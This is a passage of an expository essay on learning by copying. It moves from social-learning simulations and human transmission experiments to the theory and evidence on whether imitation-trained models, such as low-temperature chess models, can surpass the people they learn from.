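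Strategies that relied heavily on copying were remarkably successful, even when individual learning carried no greater penalty. Most theory had predicted that the best strategies would mix the two kinds of learning. The winner, *discountmachine*, learned almost exclusively by copying and took into account how long ago it had acquired each piece of information. *Why Copy Others?* attributes the success of copying to the fact that agents frequently performed the best behaviour they knew, and so unintentionally filtered information for their copiers.

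This filter can be very effective. Suppose a demonstrator has learned five behaviours at random and performs the best of them. If payoffs follow the distribution that Miu and colleagues used, a behaviour learned through INNOVATE is worth about 4 on average, while the one the demonstrator performs is worth about 13. An agent that observes a randomly chosen demonstrator therefore gets more than three times as much from its round as an agent that innovates, even if it doesn't know which demonstrators are good. Snerdwumps can't benefit in this way because each has only one behaviour.

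An agent that copies a demonstrator's chosen behaviour can do as well as the demonstrator on that behaviour, but no better. To do better than most demonstrators, it has to observe several of them and perform the best behaviour it has seen. Agents in the tournament could do this because OBSERVE also gave them an estimate of the behaviour's payoff. The result is therefore good evidence that copiers don't need to judge whom to copy, but weaker evidence about imitators that can't see payoffs.

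### Copying from the neighbours

Where copiers live affects whether good information reaches them. In Rendell and colleagues' spatial simulation, copying could spread even as mean fitness fell. Follow-up runs suggest that this happened mainly because offspring settled near their parents. When agents copied their neighbours but offspring could settle anywhere, the results were the same as in a fully mixed population. When offspring settled next to their parents but agents could copy anyone, copying still took over in some cases, though in fewer than when copying was local too.

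Individual learners can't easily return to a region full of copiers. When a mutation produces an individual learner, its neighbours copy it, become fitter than it and crowd it out. The main simulations kept the population at a constant size. In another version, an agent's chance of survival depended on its fitness, and the spread of copying reduced the population, sometimes until it died out.

In the same simulation, random copying can also raise mean fitness above that of individual learners. This requires a fairly forgiving world, with 10 possible environments instead of 1,000, and individual learning that uses up about half or more of the maximum payoff. Offspring must also start out with their parent's behaviour. Well-adapted parents have more offspring, so good behaviours become more common in the neighbourhood before anyone copies them. When Rendell and colleagues gave newborns random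 behaviours instead, the gain disappeared. Natural selection had filtered the behaviours, so neither the copiers nor their demonstrators needed to judge which ones were good.

### When knowledge builds up

The strategies so far are ways of finding a single correct behaviour, but human technology also improves by degrees. Ehn and Laland give the example of an axe. A rock will do, but sharpening it, drilling a hole in it and fitting a handle each make it better and harder to copy in full. In their model, a solution can have any number of such steps. An individual learner finds each further step with a fixed probability, and a copier has to reproduce every step correctly. A copier with a 95 percent chance of getting each step right reproduces a complete ten-step solution only 60 percent of the time.

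Pure copying doesn't help a population in this model either. Copying errors can only remove steps, so if everyone copied, the knowledge would eventually disappear. Conditional learning still raises mean fitness, but critical learning has problems because it depends on a standard for what is good enough.

If every step adds the same benefit, no such standard is stable. When each further step has an 85 percent chance of success, an agent trying to improve a solution by itself adds about 5.7 steps on average, whether it starts with three steps or 30. So if the effort is worthwhile once, it is always worthwhile. Critical learning then becomes what Ehn and Laland call individual refinement, a strategy of copying first and then always trying to improve the result. Refiners accumulated far more knowledge than any other type.

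If each step adds less than the one before, a stable standard does exist. Ehn and Laland let the benefit grow with the logarithm of the number of steps. An agent that already has $k$ steps should stop when the expected gain from another attempt no longer covers its cost $c_I$, which happens at about

$$k = \frac{p_I}{(e^{c_I}-1)(1-p_I)},$$

where $p_I$ is the probability of finding each further step. With $p_I = 0.85$ and $c_I = 1$, this is 3.3, so selection favours a standard of three steps. The population as a whole would do best with a standard of six. An agent that went on to six would bear all of the extra effort, while others could copy the result. With a standard of one step, critical learners become less fit as they take over, and their advantage disappears.

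Miu and colleagues ran their tournament to study this kind of accumulation. It offered €25,000 in prizes and attracted 51 entries, which competed first in pairs and then in larger groups. In the version with cumulative culture, agents had a fourth move, REFINE, which raised the payoff of a behaviour they already knew. Each refinement added less than the last, but about ten made a behaviour better than the best unrefined one. An agent that observed a refined behaviour acquired it with all its refinements.

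Refining usually wasn't worth the rounds it took. Agents lived for 50 rounds on average, so one that made ten refinements lost about a fifth of the rounds in which it could have earned payoffs, while a later agent could get the same behaviour in a single round. The best entries refined only under restricted conditions. One of them, *modes*, refined only in old age, when an agent had little to lose by missing a payoff. The winner, *farsightpolymorph*, stopped refining once it estimated that the behaviour around it was already highly refined.

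Miu and colleagues then matched some of the best refining entries against the simplest possible copier, which observed one behaviour and performed it for the rest of its life. The copier lost while the population's behaviour was still crude, but it could invade once the population had refined that behaviour, because almost anything it observed had a high payoff and it had spent only one round learning. As refinement advanced, populations also converged on a handful of behaviours.

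This result depends partly on how easy the tournament made copying. REFINE always produced an improvement, and a highly refined behaviour was no harder to observe than a crude one. Ehn and Laland assumed instead that complicated techniques are harder to copy, so a blind copier in their model would often lose part of one. The tournament therefore probably overstates how well blind copying works for a technique like cassava processing, but it may be realistic for products that anyone can buy ready-made.

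In Miu and Morgan's simulation, populations did best when hardly anyone innovated. Agents chose one of ten options for each of ten steps, which gives ten billion combinations. On hard tasks, a step was worth much less if it didn't fit the two steps before it. Agents inherited solutions in different ways. "Refiners" copied one randomly chosen agent and changed any step they thought they could improve. "Recombiners" took each step from one of several parents, favoring parents with better scores. Another group recombined and then refined.

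The most intelligent agents in the simulation could compare up to 1,000 combinations at once. They did 2 percent better on easy tasks if they refined after recombining, but 12 percent better on hard tasks if they only recombined and left all the original thinking to the first generation. Refiners made changes that suited one particular solution but often made the next generation's combinations worse. Recombination favoured options that worked well with most of the others in circulation.

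These agents copied blindly in that they didn't need to understand why a combination worked, but each parent's total payoff still guided what they copied. The task also stayed the same throughout a run, so information never went out of date. The final populations typically scored only about 10 percent above an average intelligent individual learner, which meets the weakest standard for outperforming the source but doesn't establish that the population beat its best innovator.

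### Experiments with people

Researchers have tested some of these ideas with chains of participants, each of whom learns from the previous ones how to make something, such as a paper aeroplane, hand-axe or basket. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* reviews such experiments and reports that solutions can improve along a chain even when nobody understands why they work, as long as people selectively copy the successful ones. This agrees with the models of success-biased copying. Improvement is also more likely when people can teach or talk to each other.

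The evidence on group size is less consistent. The same review lists larger groups among the conditions that help, but Miu and Morgan note that some experiments found no such effect. They suggest that some of the tasks were too easy, because a larger group adds little if one person can solve the problem alone. They also describe a harder task, used by Derex, Perreault and Boyd, in which the best solutions required combining discoveries from different branches of a tree. Partially connected groups discovered more than fully connected ones, whose members quickly settled on similar solutions and had less to combine.

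*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* reports a larger experiment on whether people can preserve a strategy that they rarely discover themselves. The 1,155 participants were paid to find good ten-move routes through networks of linked points, where each link was worth between −50 and +400 points. Players could reach the +400 links only by first accepting some losses, but one such link makes up for eight losses of 50. People typically failed to find the best strategy because they tend to avoid losses and take immediate gains, but machines could discover it. The experiment found that people could easily learn such a strategy and pass it on, and that machines could lastingly change how humans solved the problem.

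In this experiment, copying was valuable because the machine demonstrator had already done the difficult search. But the researchers designed the task so that the machine's strategy had a recognisable advantage, and scores in points made success easy to see. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about strategies whose benefits are harder to observe. The benefit of copying also didn't require anyone to outperform the demonstrator. A person who learned the strategy perfectly would surpass other people but only equal the machine.

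Online programming contests provide evidence from a less artificial setting. Entrants could see how well other entries performed, and *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* found that they mostly copied the most successful one. This made the entries increasingly alike, which did not require anyone to follow the majority. According to *Flexible learning, rather than inveterate innovation or copying, drives cumulative knowledge gain*, people who always copied or always innovated did relatively poorly, while the best performers copied the leader and added ideas of their own. Entrants chose their own approach, so part of the difference may be due to skill, since a strong programmer has more to add to someone else's code.

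### When uncritical copying pays

People copy without discerning what is useful, which psychologists call "over-imitation". This is odd if critical learners do better than pure copiers. One explanation is that evaluating a solution takes effort. Ehn and Laland left this effort out of their model, but they note that earlier models included it and that it creates a threshold below which evaluation isn't worthwhile.

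The earlier example, where individual learning has a net value of 0.3, gives this threshold. Being able to check and try again is worth $(1-p_s)(p_i-c_i)$, which falls as other people filter the behaviour better. If 45 percent of copies are right, checking is worth 0.165. If 82 percent are right, as in a population where everyone checks, it is worth 0.055. At 98 percent it is worth only 0.006, so almost any effort a copier spends on checking is wasted.

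But this gives people an incentive to stop checking. Suppose checking lowers a learner's payoff by 0.1. If everyone checks, each learner gets a net payoff of 0.75, but one who skips the check gets 0.80. Skipping therefore spreads until only two thirds of copies are right. At that point, 44 percent of the population still checks and everyone gets 0.65. This is a milder form of the free-rider problem in Rogers' model. The population loses just under a quarter of what it could have gained from copying but still does more than twice as well as individual learners.

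Miu and colleagues suggest that blind copying may work better for humans than for other animals, because humans live among tools and techniques that earlier generations have already improved. Rendell and colleagues make a similar suggestion about pottery decoration and rug weaving. A beginner may be unlikely to invent a pleasing pattern, but most of the patterns they see have survived because someone liked them, so copying one at random is reasonable. Published text has also gone through some filtering, since writers usually discard part of what they write.

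A copier that relies on others to filter behaviours also adopts their criteria. Agents in the tournament performed the behaviour with the highest payoff for themselves, which helped copiers because everyone in a population faced the same payoffs. In Rendell and colleagues' most varied landscape, neighbouring locations needed the same behaviour only about 20 percent of the time. Individual learners chose correctly for their own location, but pure copying couldn't spread until individual learning carried a very large penalty.

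## Why exact imitation cannot beat the best demonstrator

Without anyone to sort good behaviour from bad, a pure imitator reproduces its demonstrators' mistakes along with everything else, and a short argument seems to show that it can't outperform the best demonstrator. The argument has four premises:

1. With enough data, the imitator learns the average of the demonstrators' probability distributions.
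2. It answers by sampling from that average.
3. Its expected score is linear in its distribution, meaning that it equals the scores of the possible answers, each weighted by the probability of giving that answer.
4. Every demonstrator is equally represented on every question, and the test questions resemble the training questions.

If all four conditions hold, the imitator's expected score is the demonstrators' mean score, which can't be higher than the best demonstrator's score.

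For example, suppose a question has three possible answers, A, B and C, and A is right. Nora answers A 60 percent of the time and B 40 percent. Felix answers A 50 percent of the time and C 50 percent.

| | A (right) | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Felix | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Imitator | 55% | 20% | 25% |

The imitator is right 55 percent of the time, which is better than Felix and worse than Nora. Penalizing some mistakes more than others doesn't change this. If A is worth 1 point, B 0 and C -1, Nora averages 0.6, Felix averages 0 and the imitator averages 0.3, again halfway between them.

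### The formal version

Zhang and colleagues state the argument for $k$ demonstrators. Given an input $x$, such as a question or a chess position, demonstrator $i$ produces output $y$ with probability $f_i(y \mid x)$. A demonstrator chosen uniformly at random answers each training input, so the answers follow the mixture

$$\bar f(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x).$$

A hidden reward $r(x,y)$ scores each answer, and $R(f)$ is the average reward of a predictor $f$ on the test inputs. The learner picks the function $\hat f$ with the lowest cross-entropy loss on the training data. Transcendence means that

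$$R(\hat f) > \max_i R(f_i).$$

Their Proposition 1 is that a learner sampling from $\hat f$ without modifying it cannot outscore its best demonstrator, for any set of demonstrators and any choice of test inputs.

The proof takes three steps. The lowest cross-entropy comes from matching the frequencies in the data, so $\hat f$ is the same as $\bar f$. On any single input, the expected reward is a sum of rewards weighted by probabilities, so averaging the demonstrators' distributions also averages their expected rewards. Averaging over all the test inputs then gives

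$$R(\hat f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i).$$

The two sides are equal only if all the demonstrators are equally good.

The learner in this proof has unlimited data and can choose any function at all, so better training wouldn't help it. It has also seen every possible input, which is why the proposition holds for any choice of test inputs. Real learners don't have this coverage. Zhang and colleagues point out that chess players reach so many different positions that after about move 15 a model can't have seen what every demonstrator would do. Its move in a new position depends on how it generalises, so applying the proposition to real learners relies on the premise that test inputs resemble training inputs.

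Linearity is easier to overlook. Suppose one demonstrator always gets the first of two questions right and the second wrong, while another does the reverse. Each scores 50 percent, and so does their imitator. Now allow two attempts at each question and count it as solved if either attempt is right. The demonstrators still score 50 percent, because they repeat themselves, but the imitator solves each question 75 percent of the time. Its distribution is the same as before, but this way of scoring rewards variety. (To benefit from this in practice, someone has to recognise which attempt was right, and that is more help than a pure imitator gets.)

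An imitator that learns each step of a task separately can outperform every demonstrator on the whole task. If the two questions were steps in a task that required both answers to be right, neither demonstrator would ever succeed. An imitator that had learned each step separately, from both demonstrators, would succeed a quarter of the time. One that had learned from complete transcripts would reproduce one demonstrator or the other and always fail. The proposition therefore applies to a whole chess game or essay only if the imitator reproduces the distribution of complete games or essays.

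### How small errors build up

In practice, imitators often perform worse than even the demonstrators' average. The best-known reason is that one mistake can lead to others. For example, if a driving model drifts towards the edge of the road, its training data may not include any demonstrations from there, so it won't have learned how to steer back.

Ross and Bagnell published a standard analysis of this problem in 2010. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, restate the resulting bound for a demonstrator $\pi^*$ and an imitator $\hat\pi$ as

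$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \lesssim R\,H\,\varepsilon.$$

$J$ is the expected total reward, $H$ is the number of steps, $R$ is the maximum total reward, and $\lesssim$ means "at most, up to a constant factor". The error rate $\varepsilon$ is how often the imitator disagrees with the demonstrator, measured only in situations the demonstrator reached. If every step is worth up to one point, $R$ equals $H$ and the possible shortfall grows with $H^2$.

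A simple example shows where the square comes from. A car earns a point for every second it is on the road. Each second, it has a 0.1 percent chance of leaving the road, and once off it never gets back. On average, it loses about 5 points out of 100 over 100 seconds, and about 368 out of 1,000 over 1,000 seconds, because on a longer drive it is more likely to leave the road and has more time left to lose when it does. If it always returned after one second, it would lose only about 0.1 points on the short drive and 1 point on the long one.

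Ross and Bagnell showed that the bound can't be improved in general, even in an environment with only three states. For years this was an argument for methods like DAgger, in which an expert corrects the learner as it practises. When the learner can recover from a bad action, DAgger's bound grows only in proportion to $H$.

Foster and colleagues found that ordinary behavioural cloning is less fragile than this suggests. They counted whole runs instead of individual steps. The imitator loses nothing on a run where it always does what the demonstrator would do, and at most $R$ on any other run, so its expected shortfall is at most $R$ times the share of runs with a departure. For a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same situation, training with the logarithmic loss keeps this share below a limit that is inversely proportional to the number of recordings. If the learner uses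 the same network at every step, as language models do, the limit needn't grow with the length of the task.

In that case, the number of recordings needed grows only in proportion to $H$ when every step earns reward, and doesn't grow at all when the total reward has a fixed cap. Without further assumptions, having an expert correct the learner doesn't improve on this. Foster and colleagues also trained imitators on a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider. With rewards scaled to a common range, the imitators' shortfall didn't increase as the tasks got longer.

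These results depend on conditions that matter when the demonstrators are people. Human demonstrators vary, and with a varying demonstrator and reward at every step, the number of recordings needed can still grow with the square of the sequence's length. This dependence on length disappears if an entire answer gets a single score, as an essay might. The analysis also mostly assumes that the learner's network can represent the demonstrator's policy exactly. When it can't, next-token prediction again gets worse as the sequence gets longer, according to *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025). No one knows how closely a network could represent the millions of people who wrote a language model's training text, so we can't tell from the theory how much errors compound in long answers.

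### Information the imitator lacks

An imitator can also copy a demonstrator perfectly and still do much worse, because the demonstrator was acting on something the imitator can't see. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, give the example of drones filming a highway. The recordings show the cars' positions and speeds but not the tail light of the car in front, which the driver also uses to decide whether to speed up or slow down.

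In a simplified version with two possible actions, the driver always takes the right one, which depends on the combination of traffic and tail light. If the data leave out the light, each action appears half the time in every traffic situation. A perfect clone reproduces these frequencies, so it picks at random and scores 0.5, while the driver scores 1. Choosing the more common action wouldn't help, since both are equally common. More data wouldn't help either, because no rule that uses only the traffic can score above 0.5.

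Missing information isn't always this harmful. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim prove that cloning matches the demonstrator's performance if the imitator sees everything the demonstrator's choice depended on. Even with the tail light hidden, the clone would do as well as the driver if the light influenced the driver's choice but made no other difference to how well the drive went. Other observations may also make up for what is hidden. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives the example of a self-driving car that can't hear the horns its human demonstrators heard, but whose full view of the surrounding cars is enough for it to match them.

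The imitator may also act on the wrong cue. In an example from *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025), a human driver brakes because of a hazard, and the brake indicator lights up. In the recordings, a lit indicator goes with further braking, so the imitator learns to brake when the indicator is already on. This rule predicts the human's behaviour well but is useless when a child runs into the road. In a similar case from *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026), wind gusts that the imitator can't detect affect both the expert's steering and an irrelevant reading, so the imitator learns to steer by the reading.

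Writers often rely on information that they leave out of the text. A doctor's written opinion may rest on an examination that the text never describes, and a model trained on it can only learn which conclusions doctors tend to reach given the words on the page. The model may then produce a conclusion worded as confidently as the doctor's, without having any findings from an examination.

### Learning the manner but not the ability

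A learner with limited data can copy some parts of a demonstration more easily than others. Developers of openly available language models have trained them on the outputs of stronger commercial models such as ChatGPT. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) found that this improved the models' style and how well they followed instructions, but did much less for their factual accuracy, coding and problem solving. Crowd workers who compared the answers had trouble telling the imitators from the original, even though the imitators were clearly less capable.

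This result applies to the models and training sets of 2023, and it doesn't show that copying a model's outputs can never transfer ability. The paper recommended improving the underlying models, for instance by making them larger or pretraining them on better data. It also concluded that if two groups had equally capable underlying models, one group could easily copy the manner of the other's model. So these imitators probably fell short because they started with weaker abilities, which training on example answers did little to change. The result is also a reason for caution about human ratings, since an imitator that sounds like an expert may persuade judges that it has matched one.

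### What the guarantees leave out

Most theoretical guarantees for imitation limit how far the imitator can fall short of its demonstrator. Foster and colleagues don't assume that the demonstrator is optimal, so a guarantee that the imitator scores at most 5 points lower is consistent with it scoring 20 points higher. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim count imitation as successful when the imitator and demonstrator perform equally well. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, likewise treats matching the expert as the goal when some variables are hidden. None of these results is direct evidence that an imitator can't outperform its demonstrator.

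But the reasoning about whole runs also shows that a close copy's advantage is limited. Suppose total reward lies between 0 and 100, and the imitator does exactly what its demonstrator would have done in 99 percent of runs. The remaining runs can raise or lower its average reward by at most one point. To beat its demonstrator by a wide margin, an imitator must therefore often act differently, and there must be some reason why those differences are improvements. Similarly, Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, use cloning to match an expert, but add some knowledge about the form of the unknown reward to do consistently better.

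### Which premise each route denies

Since the argument is valid, any imitator that really beats its best demonstrator must violate at least one of the premises. The main routes by which this could happen violate different ones:

| Route | What it denies |
|---|---|
| Averaging out errors | The imitator samples from the average distribution. It favours the most common answer instead. |
| Copying the right person on each question | Every demonstrator is equally represented on every question. |
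| Combining what different people know | The test questions resemble the training questions. |
| Inferring what people were trying to do | The imitator learns the distribution of what they actually did. |
| Training on feedback | The learner stays with the demonstrators' distribution. Reward moves it elsewhere, so it is no longer a pure imitator. |

In *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, Cunningham (2023) reaches a similar list from a formal model of questions and answers. His five mechanisms are noise, specialisation, interpolation, priors and tacit knowledge.

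Cunningham uses "noise" to mean that people's answers vary, so a model that consistently gives the average answer makes smaller errors than a typical person. Specialisation works because people mostly write about what they know. A model that predicts the usual answer will discuss water like a hydrologist and insects like an entomologist, but it will also discuss astrology like an astrologer. Cunningham conjectures that if everyone answered every question, the model would learn the average of their beliefs and do worse than each person on that person's own subject. That is close to the situation in Proposition 1, and Zhang and colleagues note that transcendence may be possible when demonstrators are not equally represented.

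Interpolation is his term for filling in answers between those that different people gave. In one example from his model, the answers depend on three unknown numbers, say a = 5, b = 3 and c = 2. One person has found that a + b + c = 10 and a − b + c = 4. She can work out that b = 3, but she knows only the total of the other two, a + c = 7. A second person has found that a + b + c = 10 and a + b − c = 6. He can work out that c = 2, but he knows only that a + b = 8. Neither can work out a − b − c. A model trained on both sets of answers has enough information to find that it is 0. Neither person answered that question in the training data, so the model has no average of their answers to copy.

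A model might also outperform people because it has better priors, or starting assumptions about what patterns to expect. Cunningham imagines a language model trained on records of the planets' positions, written by people who hadn't noticed that the positions repeat in cycles. Asked a question about Venus, the model might answer as an astronomer of the time would have, but if it had to continue a sentence reporting where observers saw Venus on a certain date, it might use the cycle and give the correct position. People wrote both kinds of text, but the observation records depended on the sky as well as on the writers' beliefs. Cunningham had no clear case of a language model doing this.

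The last mechanism, tacit knowledge, relies on people being better at recognising good work than at producing it. Someone who can't write a persuasive speech may still recognise one. A model that learns to predict such judgements can search for a speech the judges would rate highly, and so produce a better one than any of them could write. The model is then no longer just sampling from the demonstrators' distribution, and Cunningham agrees that training on human evaluations isn't purely imitative.

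Cunningham thought noise and specialisation could easily take an imitator past the average person and even past the best one. He argued that an imitator would need one of the other three mechanisms to beat people's pooled knowledge. In 2023 he found little evidence either way, partly because many tests used human answers as the standard of correctness. On such a test, a model loses a mark for correctly spotting a dog that every human labeller missed.

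## Averaging out the errors of many demonstrators

People who get something wrong often get it wrong in different ways, while those who get it right agree. The right answer can therefore be the most common one even if most people miss it, and an imitator that always gave the most common answer could then beat everyone it learned from. A model trained on human answers already estimates how common each answer is, so it would need no new information to do this, only a different rule for choosing among the answers.

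### Turning a distribution into a vote

The usual rule has a setting called the temperature, written $\tau$. If the model has learned to give answer $y$ the probability $q_y$, then at temperature $\tau$ it chooses $y$ with probability

$$p_\tau(y) = \frac{q_y^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{y'} q_{y'}^{1/\tau}}.$$

At a temperature of 1, this is the learned distribution. Lower temperatures raise every probability to a higher power, which favours the larger ones, and as $\tau$ approaches 0 the most probable answer gets all the probability. (The formula that Zhang and colleagues print has $e^{q_y/\tau}$ in place of $q_y^{1/\tau}$. It has the same limit, but at a temperature of 1 it doesn't return the learned distribution, which is what they describe their chess models as using at that setting.)

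In the earlier example, Nora and Felix's imitator gave the right answer 55 percent of the time and the two wrong answers 20 and 25 percent of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, the formula squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1, which makes the imitator right 75 percent of the time. It beats Nora, who was right 60 percent of the time, although nobody has told it which answer is right.

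Zhang and colleagues describe low-temperature sampling as a majority vote among the demonstrators. If each demonstrator always gives the same answer to a question, the learned probabilities are the vote shares. A demonstrator whose answers vary casts a split vote, as Nora does when she gives one answer with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.4. "Plurality" would be more exact than "majority", because the winning answer only needs more votes than any other.

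Their Proposition 2 states that transcendence occurs at every temperature below some threshold if and only if always choosing the most probable answer scores higher than the best demonstrator. This follows because the score at temperature $\tau$ approaches the score of the most probable answer as $\tau$ approaches 0. The proposition doesn't guarantee that the most probable answer is any good, which depends on the demonstrators.

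Proposition 3 shows that an imitator can outperform even a single demonstrator. Suppose someone facing five options picks at random 70 percent of the time and otherwise gives the right answer. They are right 44 percent of the time and give each wrong answer 14 percent of the time. An imitator that samples at a low enough temperature is right nearly every time, because the demonstrator's errors are spread over four wrong answers and the right answer remains the most common. This fails if the demonstrator believes a wrong answer, because they will repeat it and no amount of data from them alone can correct it.

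The vote is less exact when an answer has several tokens, because the model chooses them one at a time. The chess models discussed below write moves character by character. Suppose 35 percent of players would play the pawn move e4, 20 percent the knight move Nf3, and another 20 percent the knight move Nc3. The pawn move is the most popular, but N is the most popular first character, so a model at a low temperature would start writing a knight move.

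### Independent errors and shared ones

A majority vote can be right more often than any of the individual voters, a result known as Condorcet's jury theorem. If people answer yes-or-no questions independently and each is right 60 percent of the time, a majority vote among three of them is right 64.8 percent of the time, among 11 about 75 percent, and among 101 about 98 percent. If each person is right only 40 percent of the time, voting lowers accuracy, and a majority vote among 101 is right about 2 percent of the time.

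It is harder for a majority vote to beat the group's best member than its average member. Ruth, from the earlier example, is right 90 percent of the time. Matching her would take a majority vote of about 40 independent people who are each right 60 percent of the time. When only Tom and Iris voted with her, the majority was right less often than she was alone.

When there are many possible answers, the voters can be much less accurate than this. Abreu and colleagues tested such a case with simulated experts and a network of invented facts. Each expert had the right version of a fact with a fixed probability and otherwise had a version with one name replaced by another of the same kind. The experts wrote short paragraphs stating what they believed, and GPT-2, a small language model, trained on 10 million of these paragraphs. When 100 experts each knew 20 percent of the facts, the model completed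 over 80 percent of the test queries correctly at a temperature of zero. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of the individual experts, as Proposition 1 would predict.

About 20 of the 100 experts know any given fact, and the other 80 give various wrong answers. If there are 40 plausible wrong answers, each gets about two votes, and the right answer wins easily. If there are only four, each gets about 20 votes, as many as the right one. The result therefore depends on how widely the errors are spread as well as how many there are.

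The errors in this experiment were independent because the program corrupted each expert's facts separately. Abreu and colleagues accept that real non-experts often share misconceptions, and they don't assume that a vote will always work. A vote can go wrong if, for example, everyone gives the right answer to a question 30 percent of the time, one tempting wrong answer 45 percent of the time, and each of five other answers 5 percent of the time. The table compares this question with the one that Nora and Felix answered.

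| Temperature | Right on Nora and Felix's question | Right on the question with a shared mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 62% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 30% |
| 0.25 | 94% | 16% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

On the second question, lowering the temperature slightly helps a little because it removes some of the rarer mistakes. Lowering it further makes the tempting answer more likely, until the imitator is always wrong. It then does worse than every person it copied, and adding more people who think the same way wouldn't help. Over a whole test, a faithful imitator's accuracy is the average share of people who give the right answer. An imitator at a temperature near zero is instead right on exactly the questions where the right answer is the most popular. If a shared misconception is the most popular answer on 20 percent of the questions, the low-temperature imitator's accuracy can't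 exceed 80 percent, however large the crowd is.

Repeated answers from a single model can share mistakes too. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, gave three openly available reasoning models 150 mathematics competition questions. They drew 16 solutions to each question and took the most common final answer, which was right 78.4 percent of the time. When it was wrong, the right answer appeared among the 16 solutions in only 43 percent of cases, so in the rest no way of counting the votes could have found it. Answers from one model probably agree on mistakes more often than answers from different people, but the same limit applies to people whenever none of them has the right answer.

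### The chess experiment

Real people's errors are partly independent and partly shared, so whether voting helps has to be tested case by case. Zhang and colleagues chose chess, where ratings are a well-studied measure of skill. They started with about a billion games played between January and October 2023 on Lichess, a free chess website. From these they made three training sets, limited to players rated at most 1000, 1300 and 1500, and trained a 50-million-parameter model on each. These caps are low for Lichess, where the mean rating is 1525 and only 5 percent of people are below 1000, according to McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*.

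The models read each game as a string of characters. They don't see a board, and nobody gives them the rules, so they sometimes produce illegal moves. To measure their strength, Zhang and colleagues had each model play 100 games against each of three weakened versions of Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game. (At a very low temperature the five attempts are nearly always identical, so this rule favoured the higher temperatures if anything.)

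At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. The paper elsewhere gives about 1450 for the model capped at 1000. Even that is a large gain, since under the standard rating formula a player rated 450 points above an opponent should score about 93 percent against them. Those two models exceeded their caps only at low temperatures, and the model capped at 1500 never exceeded its cap.

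Zhang and colleagues then looked at individual moves. They took 100 games that the model capped at 1000 had played at a temperature of 0.001 against the weakest of the three Stockfish versions. For each position, they drew 100 alternative moves at a temperature of 1 and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each. They also checked how often the model's move was among Stockfish's preferred moves.

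| Temperature | Average chance of winning | Stockfish's first choice | Among its top three | Among its top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.80% | 22.6% | 44.0% | 56.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.79% | 25.1% | 47.8% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 39.95% | 29.6% | 54.3% | 66.9% |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per position. Most of this came from a few positions where the gain was much larger, sometimes over 5 points. This fits how weak players tend to lose, since they may play reasonably for most of a game and then blunder at a critical moment. If different players blunder in different ways, the sensible move is still the most popular one. In one of the paper's examples, White has pinned Black's rook to the queen, and Black loses heavily unless the rook goes to e4. As the temperature falls, the model's choices converge on that move.

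The model still played Stockfish's first choice less than a third of the time. Its improvement came largely from avoiding bad moves, which is enough to win many more games at this level.

Most positions after the opening are too rare for a crowd of players to have voted on them, so the model's vote there is an estimate of what players of this kind would do. Zhang and colleagues showed that this kind of vote can work. They trained a simple linear classifier on points that were each labelled by one of five simulated experts, and each expert used a slightly wrong rule for dividing the points into ten classes. At low temperatures, the classifier beat the best expert if the experts' rules differed enough.

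### Why the third model failed

Zhang and colleagues attribute the third model's failure to a lack of diversity in its data. They suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like one rated 1500 who makes additional random mistakes, so voting can remove those mistakes and recover play at 1500. But a player rated 1500 doesn't play like one rated 2000 with random mistakes added, so voting can't recover stronger play.

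To check this, they measured how much players disagreed about what to play in the same position. Their measure is the entropy of the players' moves divided by its maximum, the logarithm of the number of legal moves. It is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if all the legal moves are equally common. With 32 legal moves, an even split among four of them gives 0.4. They sampled a million games from each dataset and kept the roughly 3,000 positions that had occurred more than 100 times. Disagreement fell as the dataset's cap rose from 1000 to 1300 to 1500.

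Their explanation predicts this order, but the test is weak. Positions that occur this often come almost entirely from openings and endgames, whereas many decisive blunders happen in the middle of the game. Entropy is also just as high when players are divided between two equally good openings as when they are divided between a good move and a blunder, though only the second kind of disagreement is useful. And with only three datasets, any other property that changes steadily with the cap would fit equally well. A better test would vary the disagreement among players while keeping their average skill the same.

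A simpler possibility is that all three models reached the same limit near 1500. The third would then have failed to exceed its cap only because the cap was already at that limit. The number of parameters alone can't explain such a limit, because a model of the same size can do better with other data. In *Mixture of Masters*, Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) took Zhang and colleagues' three models and a fourth of the same size, which had trained on games without a rating cap. They trained copies of each further on games by individual grandmasters. The results improved slightly as the cap rose from 1000 to 1500 and then jumped for the fourth model. But these scores were measured after the additional training, so they don't show how strong the original models were.

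Other evidence partly supports the idea that weaker players are noisy versions of stronger ones. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained a set of chess models called Maia, each on games from a narrow range of ratings. The models trained on players in the 1100s and the 1500s had the same most probable move in 74 percent of test positions, so the two groups would usually vote for the same move. In the other positions, lowering the temperature of the model trained on the weaker group wouldn't make it choose the stronger group's move.

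### Ratings and clocks

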